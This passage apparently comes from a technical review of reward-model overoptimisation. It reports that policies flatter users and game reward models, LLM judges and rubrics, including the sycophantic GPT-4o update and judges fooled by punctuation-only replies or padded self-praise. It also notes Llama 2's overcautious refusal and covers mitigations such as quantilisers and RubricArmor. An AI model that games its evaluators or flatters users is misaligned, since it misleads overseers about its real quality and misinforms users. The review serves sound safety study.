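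The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. In these methods a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger reward models were harder to overoptimise in the earlier experiments too. This may explain the apparent inconsistency with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

### How much optimisation the data can support

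Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. In a simplified model by Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested this limit in September 2026.

They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the formula

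peak gold reward = a + b × √(ln M)

accounted for 99.2% of the variation between datasets. Replacing √(ln M) with √M reduced this to 80.3%, and using M itself reduced it to 57.1%. The formula implies that each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. The trend survived when simulated noise changed about a third of the labels. Plain ln M did almost as well as its square root for the smallest proxy (99.0%), but tests with the two larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels had no added noise.

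In the model, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, or about ten times as many draws in best-of-n sampling.

The experiments support the predicted height of the peak more directly than this rule about where to stop. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human preferences, or by training a policy instead of selecting among its answers.

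### Accurate reward models can train worse policies

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons not used to train it. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on such comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. Later results from Rafailov and colleagues count against it. Among models of the same size, they found no clear relationship between the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward and the quality of its summaries.

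Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing and found that the more accurate reward model often produced the worse policy. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher. It was right on 79% of new pairs and then served as the gold reward. Smaller models learned to reproduce its choices, some by answering A or B immediately and others by writing out their reasoning first.

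The reasoning models agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the model that answered immediately reached a higher peak. The researchers expressed quality as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With reward models and policies of 4 billion parameters, the reasoning model's policy peaked at 803, while the other policy peaked at 961. The reasoning model's policy then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, that drop means the gold model would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time.

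An untrained reasoning model agreed with the gold model on only 60.0% of pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained model, yet the policy optimised against it was rated 542 at step 460. The trained model was still the better choice if optimisation stopped near the peak, but its accuracy on human-written stories did not indicate what would happen later, when the policy was producing stories unlike any of them.

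The gold model may have biased the comparison between the two types of reward model. It was trained by the same method as the smaller models that answer immediately, and it answers immediately too, so it may share their systematic errors. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference in their results.

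### Length and confident tone

Lambert considers length the easiest feature to over-optimise. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, tend to prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, but choose an answer with an error corrected only 55% of the time because they rarely notice the correction. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rates into a reward of 0.41 points for length and 0.20 for the correction. A policy would then gain twice as much by padding an answer as by fixing it, and padding is much easier to learn.

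Rafailov and colleagues measured how well answer length alone predicted a policy's implicit reward. It predicted the reward much better for their smallest model than for the larger ones, and better when the policy had to stay close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the policies were exploiting.

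Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much style can affect a ranking. The company advertised that its Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, with a rating of 1417. According to Lambert, the ranked model was an experimental version tuned for the site's voters, and it wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released was more restrained and later placed far lower. The proxy here was a public vote, but learned reward models are trained on the same kind of choice. The problem persisted in 2026, when TIGER, the system that learns a researcher's taste in ideas, subtracted points from long proposals.

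Answers can also sound thorough without being longer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates this effect from length. A language model rewrites an answer to touch on many topics without enough detail on any of them, then rewrites that vague version to be more concrete at roughly the same length. If a reward model prefers the vague version, length cannot be the reason.

Confidence causes a similar problem, because a rater who can't check a date or a dosage may judge the answer by its tone. Lambert argues that preference data can overweight supportive, confident answers and underweight accurate, suitably uncertain ones. The argument is plausible, but it is based more on typical outputs than on controlled comparisons like those for length.

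Developers' own choices can be mistaken for overoptimisation. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a running program in Linux. Many people attributed the refusal to training on human feedback, but Lambert attributes it to developers being overly cautious at the time and deliberately steering models towards safety.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is still the clearest public case of a reward signal that favoured flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

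OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The reward based on user ratings was one of several changes in the update, which also included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of each change.

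A calculation shows how adding a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points. If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, so training now reinforces flattery even though neither signal has changed.

The favourable A/B test was a poor check on the new reward, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the same kind of user ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and the test. The test also measured immediate reactions. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

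The expert testers' unease was the most independent evidence, although some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

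## How trained models exploit language-model judges and rubrics

Developers trained most of the reward models in these experiments on comparisons between answers. Many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric instead, but policies have also learned to raise the judge's score without giving better answers.

### From fitted reward models to rubrics

*POLARIS* (2026), which presents a method for training small models to write long stories, gives three reasons for moving away from fitted reward models: they reduce quality to a single number, need their own training pipeline, and can become unreliable as the policy's answers drift away from the ones they learned from. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that rubrics also extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer.

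*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric-based training back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI guided training with one fixed set of written principles for every task. More recent methods use a separate rubric for each question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric with the help of a reference answer. The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake), and gives it a weight.

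The judge then decides which criteria apply to the answer. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, the reward is

(weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question gives a weight of 5 to stating the maximum dose, 3 to warning about alcohol, and 2 to not recommending a double dose after a missed one. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but doesn't mention alcohol scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

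The judge still interprets these criteria using what it learned from text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One program reserved memory and never released it, so it would crash under sustained use. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional names, while a human expert gave it 1. Another contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive. In human-written code, tidy names and error-handling blocks often accompany careful work, which may be why the judge treated them as signs of quality.

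### Bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score into three parts:

judge score = true reward + bias + noise.

Averaging repeated gradings reduces a judge's random noise but not its consistent bias towards certain features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 independent gradings reduces it to 0.1. But if the judge gives an extra half point to every answer that praises itself, the average for those answers is still half a point too high.

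On this account, hacking occurs when the average bias term grows during training while the average true reward stays level or falls. For example, the average score could rise from 0.60 to 0.80 because the bias grew from 0.05 to 0.30 while the true reward fell from 0.55 to 0.50. The policy would then be worse at the task, but anyone looking only at the score would think it had improved.

Developers normally see only the total score. A real judge also has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which ones a policy is exploiting.

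### Planting a bias in the judge

To make the bias visible, Wang and colleagues added one of their own. One judge graded each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer contained a particular feature. Each training run rewarded one such feature: favoured words, a polite or reassuring closing, self-praise or a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, separately on instruction following and on health questions.

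They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the combined reward exceeded the rubric score by a set margin and the planted feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Six of the eight runs reached such a step.

| Planted bias | Training task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Favoured words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Favoured words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
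| Format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high among good answers as among bad ones. Policies generally took longer to exploit features with low ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces the feature along with the answers. The pattern rests on only six runs, but it held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

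Once hacking began, most of the features spread quickly, but the three-part format spread more slowly, perhaps because it was harder to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

Self-praise did the most damage. Training with the rubric alone raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with an added bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for favoured words and to 43.2 with one for a favoured tone, so these policies lost most of the benefit of training. On a test of instruction following, all three biases that led to hacking left the model below its starting score.

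A planted bonus is more consistent than a natural bias, so these runs probably make hacking easier than usual. But policies have learned similar tricks without a planted bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Yun He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that misled the rubric judge.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, studied judges with no planted bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training.

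Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had just started giving credit. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
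|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Random errors by the judge also produce some false credits, so an increase in false credits is better evidence of hacking than their starting level. By the end of the GPT-4o-mini runs, most of the new credit was for criteria that all three panel models marked as unmet. Medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

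On HealthBench, which served as a separate check, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316.

GPT-5.4 helped to sort 53,447 false credits into three kinds, which were about equally common:

- **Partial answers:** the criterion asks for the maximum dose and a warning about alcohol, and the answer gives only the dose.
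- **Unstated claims:** the criterion asks why alcohol is dangerous with the drug, and the answer only advises against drinking.
- **Imprecise matches:** the criterion asks for the risk of liver damage, and the answer mentions side effects in general.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of exploits was nearly the same for both. The mix also changed little during training, as the policies produced more of the same exploits rather than new kinds.

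The panel is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy learned to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end, so it gave no warning in the GPT-4o-mini runs.

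### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model with the medical policy trained by GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by about one point.

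One possible explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer needs is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics to test the cause.

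The result also makes the HealthBench scores, which rose for the same policy, harder to interpret. HealthBench also uses rubrics, with 76% of their weight on things an answer should contain, so it can reward the same padding. The comparison without a rubric is limited too, because a panel of language models made it, and the researchers checked that panel against human experts on individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall.

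### Judge ability and the gap with the policy

GPT-OSS-120B was harder to exploit than GPT-4o-mini. This could be because it was a better judge, or because being better put it further ahead of the policy it graded. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these two explanations using grade-school maths problems.

The policies had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion. Each judge read a solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right. The table shows results for the smaller policy over 150 steps, on problems outside the training set.

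| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

The wrong answers could be convincing. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82.

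Accuracy did not improve much under any judge. For the larger policy, the judge was the cause, because the same training raised its accuracy by 5.4 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with that reward.

Wang measured the depth of hacking as

(share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start).

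A judge that goes from accepting 26.5% of wrong answers to accepting 86% scores 0.81 on hacking depth. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, hacking was shallower when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Judge size alone predicted hacking depth poorly. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge ended at 0.37 with the smaller policy, while the OLMo judge of the same size ended at 0.85.

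Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap between policy and judge determines how quickly the policy exploits the judge. If a larger gap slows exploitation, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to exploit a 3B judge as the 1.5B policy took to exploit a 7B judge, because the first gap was larger. Instead, the 0.5B policy reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 1.5B policy. The second comparison also went against the prediction.

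This counts against the gap as the main explanation, but Wang found that 12 pairings were too few to separate the two statistically. The pairings also provide little evidence about judges that are weaker than the policy, where other researchers expect the gap to matter most. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

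Some judges accept answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrongly accepted replies of only punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time. Judges that the researchers trained to resist such replies accepted almost none. But such a flaw affects training only if the policy produces a reply that triggers it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They call it exposure:

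exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 4% of them use a trick that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about 6.1 times per step on average. A second trick that appears in only 0.3% of answers is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The policy should therefore learn to exploit the first trick sooner.

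The researchers tested 14 tricks, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" and unsupported claims to be correct. Only 19 of 174,760 maths answers from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, contained one of these tricks. They therefore added the tricks to its fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained it against seven judges.

The policy learned to exploit a trick in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the policy used most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers added just two tricks, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different tricks would be exploited first. In all six, the policy first exploited the trick with the higher exposure.

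Exposure to a trick also predicted roughly when a policy would start exploiting it. Policies usually needed a few hundred rewarded uses first, so doubling the exposure about halved the wait. But exposure predicted only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two tricks, the other trick later took over because the judge accepted it more often.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. As in the training of SciJudge, the citation-prediction model, an answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group, and an accepted answer gains more when few others are accepted. On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of answers, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which gives an advantage of about 0.7. A trick that fooled the judges therefore changed the policy much more on hard problems, where honest attempts usually failed.

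A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. One judge graded ordinary answers correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Yet the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three hard runs and the less accurate one in only one. In Raychev and colleagues' work on stories, training with a judge that agreed with their gold model 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than training with a later version that agreed 82.3%.

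Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy and tricks that researchers already knew about. Without the added examples, no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. Some newer judges are much harder to fool. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other tricks. Developers can't use exposure to anticipate a trick that nobody has thought to test.

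### Prompts written for the judge

A model can come to exploit a judge through changes to its instructions alone, with its parameters fixed. Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another and kept the versions that scored best. One system reviewed contracts, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain legal terms, so the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding faulty clauses.

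Wahi had a separate problem when tuning the judge of software quality. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge gave exactly the same score as the human experts on 80% of them. Across all 54 directories, agreement was only 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the other 39 if the results on the first 15 held. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because people had scored only the first 15 and another language model had scored the rest.

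Agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6% after four rounds of adding stricter definitions and extra rules to the judge's rubric. Requiring the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score raised agreement to 51.9%, with no change to the rubric.

In an early version, the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Because most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as an improvement.

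### Judging stories

Creative writing has no correct answer to check, so a judge's taste matters more. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by Reddit users and 100 by five recent language models. People and an LLM judge rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
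|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two groups of stories on these qualities, but the judge rated the AI stories higher on all of them. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, and identical scores like these would be useless for training.

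On the human stories, the judge's ratings of surprise were almost uncorrelated with people's (a rank correlation of 0.01). The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, which had the highest of the 11 qualities. The judge's creativity ratings were also associated mainly with elaboration, whereas people's were associated more with novelty, originality and surprise. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, so others may do better.

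One possible explanation is that post-training, which makes a model's own writing more predictable, also makes the model rate predictable writing more highly. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models by comparing each base model with its post-trained versions, both as writers and as judges.

Post-training made the stories more predictable. They became 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one model family and about 24% less surprising in the other, as measured by a model from the opposite family. But when judges were asked which story was better, post-training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the researchers could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs of stories that differed most.

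Post-training had clearer effects on other habits. It made the judges more sensitive to the length and order of the stories, and unreliable when asked which story was "more creative". One judge preferred a story with its words shuffled to the original 87% of the time. All the judges could still tell the two apart when asked which was "better". A small judge may therefore be unable to apply a criterion reliably, even if it seems clear to the person who wrote it.

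Some rubrics try to correct a judge's taste. *POLARIS*, for example, includes a criterion for predictable plots and clichés, which its developers chose after comparing AI stories with human ones. The criterion can help only if the judge recognises predictability roughly as readers do, and the ratings of surprise are a reason to doubt that it does. Fitted reward models may have an advantage here. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward models trained to predict ratings of feedback on stories matched human opinion more closely than a group of LLM judges did.

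A judge that compares two stories at a time can also miss a fault that is obvious across a collection. In one of Raychev and colleagues' highly rated runs, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. When both stories in a pair open identically, the line gives neither an advantage, so the policy isn't penalised for repeating it.

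## Methods that limit overoptimisation

No method can make a learned score safe to optimise without limit, but several can delay the fall in quality or make it less steep. Some constrain the policy, while others improve the score or keep updating it during training. Another makes the policy's exploits visible so that people can remove them.

### The KL-penalised optimum

The KL-penalised objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution. Let π₀ be the starting model and define

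π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). When this expression replaces r in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

objective = β ln Z(x) − β × KL divergence of the policy from π*.

The policy cannot change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative. The best policy is therefore π* itself.

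Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update. The prior is π₀, which reflects the human text the model learned from, and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence. The table applies the formula to an invented model that gives three kinds of reply, one of which exploits a flaw in the reward model.

| Reply | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
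|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 76% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Better | 1 | 9.9% | 23% | 36% | 3.2% |
| Exploit | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 20% | 96% |

With β = 1, the exploit stays uncommon because people hardly ever write that way. With β = 0.25, the reward overwhelms the prior.

Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, like the policy that always wrote "heads". Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should be able to write more than one text. The penalty preserves variety, but the theory gives little guidance on how large β should be.

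Gao and colleagues tested the penalty and found that it did not increase the gold reward achievable at a given KL divergence. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. At the same divergence, the penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no more gold reward, so the gap between proxy score and gold reward was wider. This is consistent with the derivation, which doesn't involve the true objective and shows only that π* has the highest proxy score of any policy at its KL divergence from the starting model.

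Limiting divergence may still be useful despite this result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes stopping at a chosen KL divergence as an implicit form of the same restraint. The training algorithm that Gao and colleagues used also discourages large changes at each step, even without an explicit penalty, and they warn that their finding may depend on the training settings. To choose β or the stopping point, a developer needs either a trusted measure of quality or a bound on the disagreement between proxy and true reward. The early-stopping rule requires such a bound.

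### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, a method that limits expected harm without measuring it. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by proxy score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantiliser, for example, picks from the top 10%.

If D(a) is the probability of an action under the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantiliser, then

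Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up the results gives

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q,

provided that no cost is negative. Suppose one human action in 10,000 would be a disaster. A 0.1-quantiliser causes a disaster at most 0.1% of the time and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 1% of the time, even if disasters get the highest scores. A maximiser would then cause one every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that quantilisers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost.

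Best-of-n offers similar protection, because it makes any output at most n times as likely. The KL penalty has no such fixed limit, and in the table above it allowed the exploit to become more than 900 times as likely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee applies. Suppose the score can overrate an action but never underrate it, and it overrates human demonstrations by at most k points on average. The quantiliser's true performance is then at least

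its average proxy score − k / q.

With k = 0.1, the deduction is 1 point for q = 0.1 and 10 points for q = 0.01. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple simulations. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. A policy trained with reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat reinforcement learning in all three simulations, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot simulation, and only at q = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

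Taylor showed that quantilisers can behave badly when they make repeated decisions. If a harmful plan takes five unusual actions in a row, a 0.1-quantiliser that chooses each action separately could make the plan 100,000 times as likely.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers using a language model prompted to write as a good and capable person. The model might still imitate someone who only believes they are good. A smaller q makes the quantiliser more capable but also selects rarer outputs, which may come from stranger characters, such as a deceptive AI posing as a scientist. The post also expresses doubt that the method is competitive, because selecting the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples and adds only about ten bits of optimisation.

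### Ensembles and shared errors

A developer can also make the proxy harder to exploit by scoring each answer with several reward models and taking the lowest score. A policy then gains from a trick only if it works on all of them. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad answer. All five overrate it only once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but the chance is still 10% if they have all learned the same mistake.

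Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to systematic errors that the reward models share.

Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors when they learn from the same comparisons, because they can all learn the raters' mistakes. They may also be built on the same language model. Adding more reward models built on Llama, for instance, would not remove the lean towards "freedom" that they inherit from it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs.

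### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means finding inputs that fool a model, then training the model on them. In 2022 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried this on a classifier. A language model continued passages of fan fiction, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone was injured. Contractors wrote examples that the classifier wrongly accepted, and the researchers added these to its training data.

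In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues found that adversarial training of a classifier increased the average time contractors took to find a new failure from 20 to 44 minutes. When contractors had a software tool to help them, the time rose from 13 to 26 minutes. A person could still fool the classifier in less than an hour, and a policy in training makes far more attempts than a person can.

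Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, apply a similar idea to rubrics before any policy trains on them. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. A language model acts as an attacker and writes a poor answer that should get full marks.
2. A verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks whether it has a serious defect.
3. If it does, a repair agent revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the change.

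The system stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without a change. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the system adds a criterion about the city's location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repaired rubrics' accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out poor answers.

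The researchers then trained three small policies with each type of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, but the size of the benefit varied. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
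| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

The corrected scores suggest that the gains did not come merely from longer answers. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the study did not compare proxy and gold scores throughout training. RubricArmor depends on its judge to recognise defects, and the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. A policy may also find exploits that the attacker missed.

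### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same tricks at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) weakens the incentive to learn them by ignoring a random part of each rubric, chosen anew at each step. Within a step, it scores all of the policy's answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

Dropout makes the reward less reliable for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each worth 4 points more than the average answer, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4, so its standard deviation is 2, while the second lead's is 1. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, not as an established explanation.

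They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The table gives this gold score for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
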